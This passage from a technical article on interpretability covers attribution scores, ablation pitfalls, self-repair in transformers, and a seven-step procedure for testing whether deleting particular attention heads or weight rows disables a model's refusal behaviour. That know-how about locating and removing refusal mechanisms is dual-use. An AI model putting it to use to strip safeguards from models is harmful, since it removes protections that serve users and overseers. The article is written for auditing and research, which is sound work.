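Agreement can help when each method already works on its own and the methods make different mistakes. Eswar and colleagues deleted only the rows that both LRP and integrated gradients placed in their lowest 30%, which would be about a fifth of all rows by their overlap figures. Perplexity rose from 10.6 to 10.7. Deleting a fifth by integrated gradients alone raised it to 39. The deletion test justifies trusting this agreement, but the three agreeing selectors fail that test.

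Two attribution methods can disagree without either being wrong. LRP and integrated gradients were each used to select the 1% of rows most relevant to compliance or refusal. Only 6% to 11% of the rows on one list were also on the other, compared with about 1% expected by chance, yet deleting the rows on either list greatly increased refusals. An auditor who used only one method would have missed most of the rows the other found, and might have mistaken the rows behind one effective edit for the location of the mechanism.

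Eswar and colleagues conclude that refusal is "redundant", in the sense that many different edits can produce it. Their experiment deleted rows that promote compliance, so it doesn't show that refusal has backups or would survive an attacker who deletes the rows that promote refusal. If compliance had a backup, deleting one set of rows would have left it intact, but deleting either set stopped much of it. Compliance therefore seems to need both sets, like the model that needs both of two heads. Another possibility is that the few rows shared by both sets account for much of the effect, which one could test by deleting only those rows.

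The best scoring method also varied between models. Integrated gradients produced more refusals than LRP in nine of ten comparisons on the two smallest Llama models, but the two methods evenly split the ten comparisons on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. A team that validates a scoring method on one model would have to test it again on the next.

### Tests of sampled Shapley values

Sampled Shapley values have done better when researchers calculated them on the same network and task they then intervened on. For example, Held and Yang improved a multilingual model by removing attention heads with negative values. COAR's scores are not plain Shapley values, but they were also fitted to deletions, and they predicted the effects of new deletions of similar size fairly well.

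Fekete and Bjerva tested Shapley scores on 67 grammatical constructions, such as subject-verb agreement, with partial success. They fine-tuned BERT and a similar model, RoBERTa, to pick the grammatical sentence from a pair, and estimated Shapley values for each model's 144 attention heads on each construction. They grouped constructions with similar scores into ten clusters. If the scores identify important heads, removing the top heads for one construction should hurt performance more on other constructions in its cluster than on those outside it.

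One study tested six clusters of constructions in BERT by removing the ten highest-scoring heads, 7% of the total. In three clusters, the damage was significantly greater inside the cluster than outside it. This happened in only two of 125 randomly formed clusters, so chance is an unlikely explanation. In the other three, the relevant knowledge may be spread over more than ten heads, or the constructions may have less in common than their scores suggest. The test didn't compare Shapley values with single-ablation effects, so it doesn't show that averaging over coalitions found anything that simpler deletions would miss.

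Comparing scores with what researchers already believe about a circuit is weaker evidence than testing them with interventions. *Circuit Fingerprints* reports that the signs of its head scores in GPT-2 small match the heads' known roles when the model completes sentences like the one about Anna and Tom. But the heads with negative scores include both heads that help the model find the right answer by detecting the repeated name and heads that suppress the right answer, so the sign alone doesn't distinguish the two.

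Scores can also match measured effects closely overall but be inaccurate for the components that score low. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) compared a gradient estimate for each attention head in Llama 3.1 70B with the measured effect of replacing that head's output. The ordinary correlation was 0.983, and the two lists of the top 20 heads overlapped by 95%, but the rank correlation over all heads was only 0.60. The ordinary correlation is dominated by the few heads with large effects, while the rank correlation gives every head equal weight. The estimate is very good for choosing heads to study, but much less reliable for deciding which of the remaining thousands matter least.

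## When a score and an ablation disagree, which should be believed?

If the question is what deleting a particular attention head will do, a correctly done ablation is better evidence than a score because it tests that deletion directly. But an ablation can mislead if the code switches off something other than the head, or if the real question is a different one, such as what the head does while the model is intact.

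Shapley and Banzhaf values are averages of ablation results, so a bug in the ablation code affects every measurement behind them and is no reason to prefer the score. A better reason to look beyond a single ablation is that it may not answer the question being asked, though averaging over coalitions doesn't always answer that question either.

### Switching off the wrong thing

Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found a mistake in existing ablation code and reproduced its effects in GPT-2 small. Each of the 12 heads in a layer produces 64 numbers, which the layer joins into a list of 768 and multiplies by a matrix. Ablating one head means zeroing its 64 numbers before this multiplication. The code instead zeroed 64 of the resulting numbers, each of which combines contributions from all 12 heads.

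Huang tested both versions on a copying task. The model saw four words, then the first three again, and had to supply the fourth. For each of the 144 heads, Huang measured how much ablation lowered the log-probability of the right word. The effects from the two versions correlated at only 0.057, and their top five heads did not overlap. The faulty code runs normally and produces a ranking, so the problem can't be seen in its output. Huang therefore checks beforehand that the intervention zeroes exactly the intended numbers.

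With the ablation corrected, Huang chose the five most important heads on half of the examples and measured their effects on the other half. The ranking of all 144 heads was almost the same on both halves, with a rank correlation of 0.974. Ablating one of the five lowered the right word's log-probability by 0.412 on average, which cuts its probability by about a third. The average was 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for other heads from the same layers. None of 1,000 random draws of either kind matched the chosen five's average effect.

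It is less clear that these heads are specialised for copying. Huang also tested how ablating them affected simple addition, using log-probability instead of accuracy because GPT-2 small already got every sum wrong. The effect was larger on copying than on addition by 0.139, but randomly chosen heads showed at least as large a difference in about 8% of draws (p = 0.078). In a larger rerun, the difference shrank to 0.056 (p = 0.274). In DistilGPT2, a smaller model, the top five heads did pass this test (p = 0.001).

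The five heads in GPT-2 may therefore matter for copying because they matter for nearly everything. Their positions fit this explanation. Three are in the first layer, so they can't be induction heads, which complete repeated patterns using information from an earlier layer. The experiment also ablated the heads one at a time and averaged the results, so it doesn't show what removing all five together would do.

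### When the rest of the network compensates

Even a correct ablation can make a component look less important than it normally is, because later parts of the network may compensate, which researchers call self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in *The Hydra Effect*, using 1,209 factual prompts and a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They measured each layer's direct and total effects on the logit of the predicted word. The direct effect is what the layer's output adds to that logit with all other layers held fixed. The total effect is how much the logit drops when they replace the layer's output and let later layers respond.

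For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, since an ablation can also disrupt later layers that use the missing output. After McGrath and colleagues ablated one attention layer, a later attention layer contributed more than usual, and some late blocks of neurons, which normally lower the predicted word's logit, lowered it less. At the middle layers, these responses restored about 70% of the loss. Judged by the ablation, a layer that normally adds 1 to the logit would seem to add only 0.3.

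The 0.3 is the right figure for someone who wants to delete the layer, because the compensation will also happen after the real deletion, but it is the wrong measure of what the layer does in the intact model.

Some of this compensation happens without a backup. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated single heads on ordinary text and found that repair was incomplete and varied greatly from word to word. They attribute perhaps 30% of the repair to normalisation, the step in which a model divides its activations by their overall size before computing the logits. Removing a head usually makes the activations smaller, so the division amplifies whatever is left. This can happen even when the head is in the last layer with no component after it.

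Real backups also exist. In GPT-2 small, three heads do most of the copying of the right name in sentences like the one about Anna and Tom. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three changes the logit difference between the right and wrong names by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the three heads and their backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

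To find backups, Gong and colleagues measure each remaining head's ablation effect before and after removing the main heads, and rank the heads by how much the effect grows. This ranking separated the eight known backups from other heads with a score of 0.941, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.665. When other sets of three heads were removed instead, with similar damage, the score was about 0.40, so the backups respond to the loss of the main heads, not to damage in general.

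### Backups or opposition that was already there?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair happens because some components constantly oppose others, and this opposition weakens when its target does. On this account, self-repair isn't a reaction to damage. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect on the answer. They set these neurons to various points between their values for a true statement and for its false counterpart, and measured how much neurons and other small components later in the network contributed.

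They describe the result as a straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

λ is 1 when the main neuron has its normal value, 0 at the midpoint between the two statements, and −1 when it has the value for the opposite statement. E is the later component's contribution to the right answer. Of 81 components, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative. A component with a negative slope contributes more to the right answer as the main signal weakens. Lines fitted at three values of λ also predicted the contributions at two others fairly well, so these components don't seem to stay idle until something breaks.

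The evidence covers one task, and Ahmad and colleagues chose components whose weights were connected to words for truth and falsity, so it doesn't rule out idle backups elsewhere. It does show why a single ablation is hard to interpret. Each ablation tests only one point on the line, and the data determine which point. If a neuron's output is 4 for a true statement and 6 for its false counterpart, zeroing it on the true statement corresponds to λ = 5, which makes the signal for "true" five times its normal strength rather than removing it.

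Layers can also oppose each other when nothing has been ablated. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven model families, each layer partly reverses what the previous one wrote. This correction can't be the whole explanation for self-repair, because GPT-2, where self-repair was first found, was one of the two exceptions.

How badly an ablation understates a component's normal role can depend on the size of the model. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, removed name-copying heads from Pythia models of different sizes. They write the drop in the model's output as

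$$H = D - R - B - N$$

D is the direct contribution the removed heads made before removal. R is how much the suppressing heads' effect weakens, B is the change in all other heads and neuron blocks, and N is the effect of normalisation. They also held some of the responding heads at their normal outputs so these heads couldn't compensate. The table gives results in logits. Both models normally favour the right name by about 4.3.

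| | Pythia, 410 million parameters | Pythia, 12 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contribution removed | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Drop in output when everything can respond | −0.07 | 0.58 |
| Drop when selected backup heads can't respond | 0.08 | 0.88 |
| Drop when suppressing heads can't respond either | 0.73 | 1.02 |

An ordinary ablation in the small model would make the removed heads look slightly harmful, though they contribute 0.80 logits to the right answer. In the large model, it would show most of their contribution. Gupta and colleagues link part of this difference to the suppressing heads, which subtract about 1.1 logits in the small model but only 0.2 in the large one, so there is less suppression to release when the other heads are removed. Although the study covers only one task, an auditor shouldn't assume that a safeguard that survives a deletion in a small model will survive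 a similar one in a larger model.

A Shapley value gives credit to components whose role an ablation hides because they have backups, but it can't show which component normally produces the behavior. Suppose head P makes the model refuse, and head K takes over only when P is missing. The model refuses if either head is present, so v is the same as for a model in which both heads are always active and either is enough to cause refusal. Each head has a Shapley value of 1/2 in both models. Showing that P normally causes the refusal requires ablating P while holding K at its usual output, and no coalition in the game does that.

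### Removing a signal and transferring it

Researchers can check an ablation result with a second kind of intervention. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) require heads to pass both an ablation test and a patching test. Each prompt contains 200 symbols, some B and some C, and the model chooses between two words. Changing the number of Bs from 50 to 150 changes the model's preference between the words by Δ, and they look for the heads responsible for that change.

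The ablation test sets the chosen heads to zero and measures how much of the difference disappears. The patching test gives the heads their average outputs from prompts with the other count, and measures how closely the change in preference, Γ, matches the full difference:

$$\text{shrink} = 1 - \frac{|\Delta_{\text{ablated}}|}{|\Delta|}, \qquad \text{match} = 1 - \frac{|\Delta - \Gamma|}{|\Delta|}$$

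A score of 1 is perfect on either test. The patching test runs in both directions, from many Bs to few and from few to many.

The same tests work for refusal if Δ is the difference in refusals between harmful prompts and harmless versions of them. Suppose the model refuses every harmful prompt and no harmless one. A head that detects harm outputs 1 on harmful prompts and 0 on harmless ones. The table shows the results of testing a single head in four possible models.

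| How the model refuses | Shrink | Match, harmful values put into harmless prompts | Match, harmless values put into harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| This head alone detects harm | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two heads detect harm and either is enough | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Two heads detect harm and the model needs both | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Another head detects harm, but refusal needs this head's constant output | 1 | 0 | 0 |

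The last row is the main reason not to rely on ablation alone. Zeroing the head ends the refusals, but swapping its outputs between prompts does nothing because the head carries no information about harm. The second row shows the opposite problem. Ablating the head shows no effect because another head preserves the difference, but patching shows that the head can cause a refusal. The two match scores average 1/2 in both the second and third rows, so Li and colleagues are right to report the directions separately.

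In the language model Pythia-410M, one head was enough for one ordering of the symbols, with a shrink of 0.906 and an average match of 0.974. For another ordering, 12 heads, the most the researchers allowed, gave a shrink of only 0.655 and an average match of 0.759. The researchers then tested whether heads chosen on symbols mattered in an ordinary-language task where the model judged which of two claims had more reports supporting it. Ablating eight such heads lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random heads from the same layers and 15.2 for heads chosen on the language task. The researchers can't yet tell whether the shared heads weigh evidence or only help produce a "yes" or "no".

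### Testing a claim that five heads carry refusal

Suppose a developer claims that five attention heads are responsible for a model's refusals. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) comes close to testing such a claim. In three models, ablating the five heads most aligned with a refusal direction weakened activations along that direction more than ablating random heads did. Patching the five heads into control prompts strengthened those activations. But these experiments measured activations, not whether the models refused, and the paper doesn't claim to have found a complete circuit.

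Refusal may also be spread much more widely. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) measured how much each head in OLMo-3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, adds to the model's refusal direction. The top five heads supply about 31% of what the heads contribute specifically to refusal, and it takes 67 heads to reach 80%. The neuron blocks also add a large share. These are direct contributions, so deleting five heads could still disable refusal, but the figures make that less likely.

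A thorough test of the developer's claim would have seven steps.

1. State the intended change and the result it should have, for example that deleting the five heads' weights will cut refusals of harmful requests from 95% to below 10%. Similar interventions can have opposite results. Reblitz-Richardson reports that ablating OLMo-3's refusal direction cut refusals from 25% to zero. On another set of 100 requests, removing the same direction from the output of a single layer raised them from 62% to 78%.
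2. Match the replacement value to that change. For deleted weights it is zero, written in before the layer mixes its heads.
3. Ablate all five heads together, since a second deletion can add to the damage from the first or undo it. Judge full responses to harmful and harmless requests, and count changes in both directions. The 16-point rise in OLMo-3 came from 33 new refusals and 17 new answers to requests it had refused before.
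4. Test what remains. With the five heads gone, measure the effect of ablating each other head and look for effects that have grown. For a model with 1,000 other heads, this takes about 2,000 runs over the test prompts, including the measurements with the five heads still on.
5. Test the set alone. Leave the five heads on, give every other head its output from a harmless version of the prompt, and see whether the model still refuses. State whether the neuron blocks keep their normal outputs too, because they may be doing much of the work.
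6. Repeat the joint ablation with random sets of five heads from the same layers, leaving out the claimed five. With such a control, Eswar and colleagues showed that the extra refusals depended on which rows they deleted, not only on which layers the rows came from. If the claimed set does more damage than all of 99 random sets, the p-value is 0.01.
7. Repeat the tests on prompts that played no part in choosing the heads, including other topics, other languages and attempted jailbreaks. If the edited model refuses none of 300 new requests drawn at random, its true refusal rate on such requests is probably below 1%.

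Several results would overturn the claim or force the developer to narrow it.

| Result | What follows |
|---|---|
| The model still refuses most harmful requests without the five heads | Deleting them doesn't disable refusal. They may still do the work in the intact model, which one can test by holding the other heads at their usual outputs |
| Refusals end, but answers to harmless questions become incoherent | The deletion damaged the model in general, so it isn't evidence about refusal |
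| Refusals end, but they also end when random sets from the same layers are deleted | There is nothing special about these five heads |
| Refusals end, but the five heads alone don't produce them | The model needs these heads, but they don't carry refusal by themselves |
| The five heads alone produce refusals, but so does the model without them | The model has a backup, so its safeguard doesn't depend on these five |
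| The results hold only on the prompts used to choose the heads | The claim doesn't extend beyond those prompts |

The full claim holds only if deleting the five heads stops the refusals and changes little else, the five can produce refusals without the other heads, random sets of heads pass neither test, and all of this holds on new prompts. A low Shapley value for one of the heads wouldn't overturn these results, and if the model kept refusing without the five, the claim would fail however high their values were.
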